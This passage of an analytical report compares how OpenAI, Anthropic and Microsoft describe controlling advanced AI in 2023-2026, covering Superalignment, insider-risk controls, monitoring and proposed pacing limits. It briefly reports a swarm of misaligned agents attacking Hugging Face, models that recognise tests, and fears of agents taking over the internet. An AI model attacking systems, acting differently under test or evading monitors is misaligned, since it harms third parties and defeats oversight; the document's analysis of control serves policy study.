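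| Date in 2026 | Measure | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Before June | Agents' work for each day of human work in OpenAI's research organisation | Less than 1 day |
| Mid-August | The same | 3.1 days |
| Mid-August | Median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents, at the prices customers pay | Over $600 |
| From April | Product engineers whom Anthropic moved to security work | About 150 |
| August | Computing that OpenAI adds to monitor a model | About 20% of the computing it monitors |
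| Second half of the year | METR's access to each of two new Anthropic models | Ten business days |

The first three rows show how far companies are automating AI research, and the others show some of their effort on control. The units differ, so there is no sensible way to calculate a ratio. The figure of 3.1 days probably includes agents that work on safety, because OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher. The figure measures the amount of work, not its value. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed someone to step in at least once.

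Fortune (2026) reports the move of 150 engineers, but the number is hard to judge without knowing how many people already worked on security or how many work on capabilities. There are no good public figures for how many safety staff the leading companies employ in total, how much they spend on safety, or what share of their agents' time goes to it. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that nearly all the evidence on automated AI research comes from patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies.

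The rise from less than 1 to 3.1 days of agents' work for each human day shows how quickly the burden of checking could grow. If a person needs one hour to check ten hours of an agent's work, checking everything takes about two and a half hours of an eight-hour day at 3.1 days of agents' work, and the whole day at ten. Beyond that, people have to check less, work faster or leave some of the checking to AI.

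Without better figures, the best evidence is the judgement of people who can see both sides. OpenAI wrote in September that it "cannot assume" safety will keep pace with its models. According to Mills, the head of alignment at Anthropic wrote the same month that development was quickly becoming too fast for the company to keep safe. Although these statements are not measurements, they are more credible because they don't help to sell a product.

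### When competition rewards safety

Competition can also give companies a reason to wait. In the two-company example, a company is better off waiting, even without a penalty, if finishing the checks attracts customers or talented staff worth more than 2.

Amodei says companies do compete to adopt responsible practices, which he calls a "race to the top". Many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers and the media. He also accepts that competition drives companies to cut corners, and that a company has more influence when it leads, although leading speeds up the whole field.

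His account is plausible, but he has an interest in its being true, and he doesn't say how many recruits mattered or which practices spread. A competitor's comments offer some support. Altman said in September that OpenAI's shift towards safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). That confidence is commercially valuable, especially to a company preparing to sell shares.

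But customers and recruits can reward only what they can see. They can see that a company has announced a six-week delay, but not whether its staff used the time well, and they may never hear about a model used only internally. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". Until outsiders can verify what a company has done, one that only appears careful can win much of the same reward as one that is careful, while giving up less.

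## How companies describe the question of control

Outsiders learn how careful an AI company is mainly from what it publishes. Between February 2023 and November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft described control in at least six ways. The description a company chooses affects whether it assigns the work to its own scientists, as a research problem, or leaves much of it to people outside the company, as an international problem.

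### Control learned through release

In February 2023, three months after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, its strategy for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. In the post, Sam Altman argued for releasing gradually more powerful systems and learning from each one, because a sudden jump to a very powerful system might leave only "one shot to get it right". Gradual release, he argued, would let people discover what goes wrong while the stakes were low and give governments time to write rules.

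On this view, a developer learns to control its systems largely after release. That is reasonable if mistakes with weak models are survivable and the lessons still apply to strong ones. Both conditions now look less certain. A developer can learn little about a model that recognises tests by studying an earlier one that couldn't. The attack on Hugging Face also came mostly from a model that OpenAI never planned to release, so gradual release could not have exposed the problem first. OpenAI learned a lot from the attack, but some of the harm fell on Hugging Face.

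Altman promised that if the dangers of deployment began to outweigh the benefits, OpenAI would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment". The promise doesn't specify who would judge whether they did, and OpenAI could keep it by releasing the next model to fewer customers. A reader commenting on *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, a review by someone who had seen Altman's draft, took it to mean that the company was ready to stop releasing models, which is more than Altman promised.

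### A technical problem with a deadline

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a research team called Superalignment and gave it four years to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence. In the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company said it had no way to steer or control such a system. Its existing methods depended on people supervising models, and people would not be able to reliably supervise something much smarter than themselves.

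OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as good as a human one, and then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. It first had to know that it could trust this researcher. It would use AI to help people evaluate work that was too hard for them, and search automatically for bad behaviour and for problems inside the model. It would also train some misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said in an interview that he had no answer for how to align a vastly smarter system. He thought aligning the next generation of models was a substantially easier problem.

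To succeed by its own demanding standard, OpenAI had to convince the machine learning and safety community that the problem was solved. But it committed to no action if it could not reach a very high level of confidence, and said only that it hoped its findings would then help everyone plan.

The team lasted less than eleven months. Sutskever left in May 2024, Leike announced his resignation two days later, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. The company had promised the team's work 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said it never received anything close to that and that managers routinely refused its requests for more. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. His sources were anonymous, and one disagreed with the others about when the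 trouble began, but Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

The promise was also too vague to check. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% a year for four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% a year until a large final instalment. The promise covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by the day of the announcement. If the company's total then tripled every year, the full 20% would be about 0.7% of the total after three years.

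After Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman replied that OpenAI needed "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. They put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. Altman had used almost the same phrase about gradual release in February 2023, so OpenAI had returned to its earlier description of the problem.

OpenAI kept the Superalignment team's plan after disbanding the team. In September 2026 Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, described OpenAI's most urgent goal as building an automated AI researcher and working with it on alignment. The plan's original four-year deadline is July 2027.

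### An obvious precondition

By November 2025 OpenAI was describing control as a condition everyone already accepted. Rediff's *OpenAI WARNS Of Superintelligence Risks* (2025) reports the company's view that "obviously" nobody should deploy a superintelligent system before they can "robustly align and control" it. OpenAI added that this would take more technical work.

OpenAI states the plainest rule in any of these texts, that no company may deploy a superintelligent system it cannot "robustly" control. But each of the rule's main terms leaves a loophole. A company could use such a system only for its own research and argue that it had not deployed anything, or decline to call the system superintelligent. Nobody has defined "robustly" either. The rule also applies to every company, so it places no special duty on OpenAI.

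To help fill these gaps, OpenAI suggested that frontier companies agree on standards for control evaluations, which test whether safeguards hold when a model works against them. It also wanted research to inform a global decision about whether to slow development as systems approached recursive self-improvement.

### A design choice

That same month, Microsoft presented control as something developers choose when they decide what to build. In *Toward Humanist Superintelligence*, Mustafa Suleyman (2025), who runs Microsoft's AI business, argued that the real question was whether people could shape AI to help humanity flourish. The text that interest.co.nz published defines humanist superintelligence as advanced AI "designed to remain controllable, aligned, and firmly in service to humanity". Suleyman wanted to build systems for particular fields instead of "an unbounded entity with total autonomy".

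Limiting a system to one field is a form of control, since a model that only reads medical scans has little opportunity to attack a server. But Suleyman defined superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance at all tasks, and a system confined to one field would not meet that definition. Microsoft would either build something less than superintelligence, which might be wise, or build a general system and need another way to keep it controllable.

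Suleyman's view also assumes that developers get the system they designed, and so does Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models. Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed", produced by repeating a simple training step an enormous number of times, and calls large training runs experiments that sometimes surprise the people running them. If he is right, a developer can choose what to train for but has to find out afterwards whether the training succeeded.

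One company's choice also cannot bind its competitors. A year later, Suleyman said that "there is no path forward without regulation" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI leaders beg*).

### An insider risk

On October 10, 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed "setting aside the hard problem of alignment" and starting with engineering (Nadella, 2026, *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*). He wants companies to treat AI models the way they already treat powerful employees who might make a mistake or fall under someone else's influence. Companies establish who each employee is, limit what that person can reach and keep records.

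Nadella's main principle is to separate the supply of intelligence from authority over it. In his view, the controls on what a model can access and do must sit outside the model. This extends a 1970s rule that a program must not be able to tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. Every meaningful action should leave a tamper-proof record that people can read. No model should verify its own work, and an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. Nadella also insists that people be able to read a model's reasoning, though he doesn't think they can depend on it.

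He warns that a company that uses AI to check AI can end up with an opaque model inside an opaque system that directs its work, monitored by another opaque model. He calls these "nested black boxes".

Nadella's description is the most practical of the six, and a company could apply much of it now. For example, OpenAI already asks for tamper-proof records in its training guidelines. Nadella also says that an organisation that uses a model is responsible for what the model does, whatever the supplier has promised.

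The comparison with employees fails when a model is much more capable than the people guarding it, or when many copies act together. A company seldom has to deal with 700 insiders who join the same attack within days. Nadella's only answer is that more advanced models will need more advanced containment, and that the industry must agree on standards for it. Pachocki instead wants alignment that makes future models hold human values whether or not they believe people are supervising them, because he expects monitoring to become less reliable.

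Nadella's advice would also benefit Microsoft, which sells software for managing identities and permissions and offers its customers several companies' models. The advice may still be sound, but he did not commit Microsoft to anything specific.

### A problem no company can solve alone

In autumn 2026 the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic argued that no company could keep AI under control alone. Pachocki wrote on September 6 that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own when necessary, but that "broader interventions" were needed. He wanted the companies' voluntary frameworks to become widely mandated safety bars, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies.

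Six days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps. The first is embedded evaluators, which Anthropic has agreed to admit. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. This would need government support because the law makes some coordination between competitors difficult. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

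Altman and Brockman followed on November 30 with their proposal for agreed limits on superintelligence. VandeHei and Allen quote them as warning that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". The warning departs sharply from the Superalignment announcement, which treated steering a superintelligence as an alignment problem. If Altman and Brockman are right, a company could solve that problem completely and still have to limit how capable its systems become.

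In an interview on November 18, Altman said that people could lose control to AI by accident or hand it over deliberately, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). Altman and Brockman agree that giving it away would be a "terrible idea", but differ on the risks and safeguards.

OpenAI was already appealing for collective action in May 2023. *Governance of superintelligence*, by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, suggested that companies might agree to limit the growth of AI capability to a certain rate per year. It also called for an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to inspect the most powerful systems. Within five months that year, OpenAI presented control as something to learn by releasing systems, a task for governments to organise, and a problem for its own researchers to solve.

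OpenAI's leaders have changed their view of stopping. In 2023 they thought it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" to stop the creation of superintelligence. In 2026, as Constantin reports, Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future. The two positions are compatible, since the first is a prediction and the second is a preference, but the later statement accepts that not building it might be the right decision.

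The word "control" means different things in different texts. The body of *Planning for AGI and beyond* never uses it and calls for "aligned and steerable" models instead. *Governance of superintelligence* uses it once, for users' control over how their own AI behaves. The Superalignment announcement uses the word or a form of it three times, always for what researchers can do to a model. Nadella uses it seven times, five of them in the plural and mostly for security measures. Pachocki uses it once, for humanity's control of the future. Five texts are too few to represent the industry's language, but they show that two executives can both promise "control" and mean different things.

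### Why Amodei rejected a pause in 2023

Amodei has explained his change of view in the most detail. In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Amodei writes that the idea "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

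In January 2026, Amodei still opposed slowing down, calling the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". In June, he wrote that Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models were a real danger to cybersecurity, and that serious risks from AI autonomy "may not be far behind". By September he wanted to slow down. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He feared that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

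He still rejects a pause, but he has changed his view of slowing down. He argues that current models are so informative that an extra year or two, if used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

His test, whether anyone could use the extra time, is a good one, but he applies it too narrowly by considering only alignment experiments. Governments and companies could also have used a pause in 2023 to train auditors and agree on standards, which they were still trying to do in December 2026. OpenAI also disagreed about the experiments, writing in July 2023 that it could study many alignment problems on the models it already had, though it did not ask for a pause either.

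He wants one or two extra years but expects the danger in as little as six months. The steps Anthropic has taken on its own, a 14-day wait and a six-week delay, add far less time than he wants, which is presumably why he asks for a law.

### What each speaker is bound to do

The table compares the six descriptions in the order in which they appeared, except that it leaves the collective view until last.

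| Description | What counts as control | When it must exist | Who must act | What the speaker is bound to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned through release (OpenAI, February 2023) | Experience with weaker systems, and the ability to adjust | It grows from one release to the next | Developers and society | Change its release plans if the dangers come to outweigh the benefits |
| Technical problem (OpenAI, July 2023) | A much smarter system follows human intent | Within four years | Machine learning researchers | Devote 20% of the computing power it had secured |
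| Precondition (OpenAI, November 2025) | Robust alignment and control | Before deployment of superintelligence | Anyone who might deploy it | Nothing beyond the general rule |
| Design choice (Suleyman, November 2025) | A system with a limited field and limited autonomy | From the design stage | The developer | Avoid building a system with total autonomy |
| Insider risk (Nadella, October 2026) | Authorised people can observe, restrict and stop a model | From the start of a model's use | Every organisation that uses models | Nothing specific |
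| Collective problem (Pachocki, Amodei, Altman and Brockman, autumn 2026) | People can still monitor and limit AI as it improves | Before each large step in capability | Companies and governments together | OpenAI: hold back scaling "as needed"; Anthropic: admit embedded evaluators |

Outsiders can enforce a commitment, or even hold a company to it in public, only if it names at least a threshold at which it applies, a test, a decision-maker, a date and a consequence. The next table applies this standard to one broken promise and two recent ones.

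| | Superalignment, July 2023 | Altman and Brockman's limits, November 2026 | Anthropic's 14-day wait, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | AI "much smarter than us", with no measure | Promised, but with no level | A new frontier model |
| Test | Evidence that convinces the research community | Perplexity for capability; nothing specific for safeguards | None |
| Decision-maker | Nobody named | Nobody named | Anthropic |
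| Date | July 2027 | None | 14 days |
| Consequence | None | None | The model can't help improve later ones during the wait; no penalty if Anthropic breaks the rule |

Anthropic's promise of a two-week wait is the smallest commitment and does best, probably because Anthropic controls everything the wait involves. The limits on superintelligence would require competitors to agree, so Altman and Brockman could not have filled in every row alone. They could still have proposed a first number or said what OpenAI would do if nobody else joined.

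Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. This is a larger promise than any in the table, since stopping is the most serious consequence a company could name. But it depends on Anthropic's own beliefs, and outsiders have no way of knowing when those have changed.

Superalignment also shows that these five items are not enough. OpenAI's promise specified a percentage and a period of years, which is more detail than most later statements give, but nobody outside the company could see how much computing power the team received. The public found out only because people familiar with the team talked to a reporter. Embedded evaluators could check such promises if they had access to budgets as well as models.

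### Regulatory capture

Critics of the autumn statements disagree about what is wrong with them. David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" and thinks it would do too much, for the wrong reason. VandeHei and Allen quote him arguing that a large company can spread the fixed costs over a single family of models, while other businesses increasingly use many small custom ones.

The costs support his argument if the rules apply to every model. Suppose an assessment costs $5 million. A company with $10 billion in revenue and one family of models would spend 0.05% of its revenue. Businesses with 200 custom models between them would spend $1 billion. If the rules cover only frontier models, those businesses would pay nothing. OpenAI asked for such an exemption as early as 2023.

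VandeHei and Allen also report the reply from safety advocates, who worry that people can download small models and customise them until few safeguards remain. This is a reason to regulate small models too, but doing so would bring back the cost that Sacks objects to. Whether the charge of regulatory capture is fair therefore depends mainly on where lawmakers set the threshold, which they can decide without knowing anyone's motives.

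### Too little, too late

Eli Lifland and Zvi Mowshowitz, who both write about AI risk, think the companies ask for too little. Both respond to Amodei's claim that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks achieving this would take many years. Mowshowitz calls Amodei's view the "operational excellence" theory of alignment, which holds that careful work and moderate caution are enough. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, but objects that Amodei asserts the rest of his view without arguing for it.

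Mowshowitz also doubts Amodei's "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's good practices. He argues that a company that leads to set an example also pushes its rivals to build superintelligence sooner, which isn't worth it if the example is "still woefully inadequate". He adds that recruits may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give other companies a false idea of what attracts staff. Amodei answers that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it has sometimes done so, but not always.

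OpenAI faces a similar complaint that its work does not match its words. Constantin (2026) points out in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that Pachocki called for a slowdown on the same day that OpenAI reported 3.1 days of agents' work for each day of human work. Mowshowitz praised Pachocki's candour, but noticed the essay's admission that OpenAI believes it could make its models better at mathematics if it focused on that, and has chosen instead to prioritise recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research. If OpenAI can choose its research priorities in this way, it could also choose to avoid the most dangerous research.

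Pachocki argues that the world will need powerful, aligned AI to protect it from other AI, and that OpenAI has only a short time to secure critical systems. He calls this the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly, but warns against letting it become "an excuse for recklessness". The argument justifies building defensive tools, but it is less clear that it justifies automating the research that produces the next model, which the companies themselves describe as a source of the danger.

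### Danger as marketing

Some people suspect that the warnings are advertising, because a company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also promoting its power. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, treats Altman's concern as material for a satirical newspaper because he runs one of the companies responsible for the progress. The timing can also look convenient. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* notes that Anthropic had filed a draft for its share sale in early June and released Claude Fable 5 in the same week as the article. In the June essay, Amodei rejected the idea that the industry merely has a public relations problem, writing that public concern is justified and that openness about real risks is part of democratic accountability.

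The best reply to doubts about the companies' motives is that many of their leaders wrote about these risks long before they were billionaires. Malo Bourgon, who heads MIRI, made this point on the podcast Clearer Thinking, though he declined to guess what the leaders really think. Amodei was working on AI safety in 2016, years before Anthropic existed. Those early writings are hard to explain as advertisements for products that nobody had built, but a sincere belief can also become useful to a business later.

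A general warning is weak evidence of whether a company is sincere, because sincere and cynical companies would both issue one. If a sincere company would do so 90% of the time and a company seeking publicity 80% of the time, someone evenly divided between the two explanations should move only from 50% to 53% in favour of sincerity. An action that slows the company's own work is stronger evidence. If a sincere company would pause training 50% of the time and a company seeking publicity 10%, a pause should move the same person from 50% to 83%. These percentages are invented, and a pause can have other motives, such as fear of another breach. Even so, outsiders can learn more about OpenAI's sincerity from its interrupted training runs than from its essays.

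A warning can also be true whatever the company's motive for giving it. *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab* (Newton, 2026) calls frontier companies "lousy messengers" on safety in its subtitle, but says it would be foolish to ignore them. Outsiders have already confirmed part of what OpenAI said about the Hugging Face attack by reading the agents' messages, so its motives for disclosing the attack hardly matter. Motives matter much more when Anthropic promises to stop if it loses confidence, or OpenAI promises to hold back "as needed", because outsiders can't yet check either promise.
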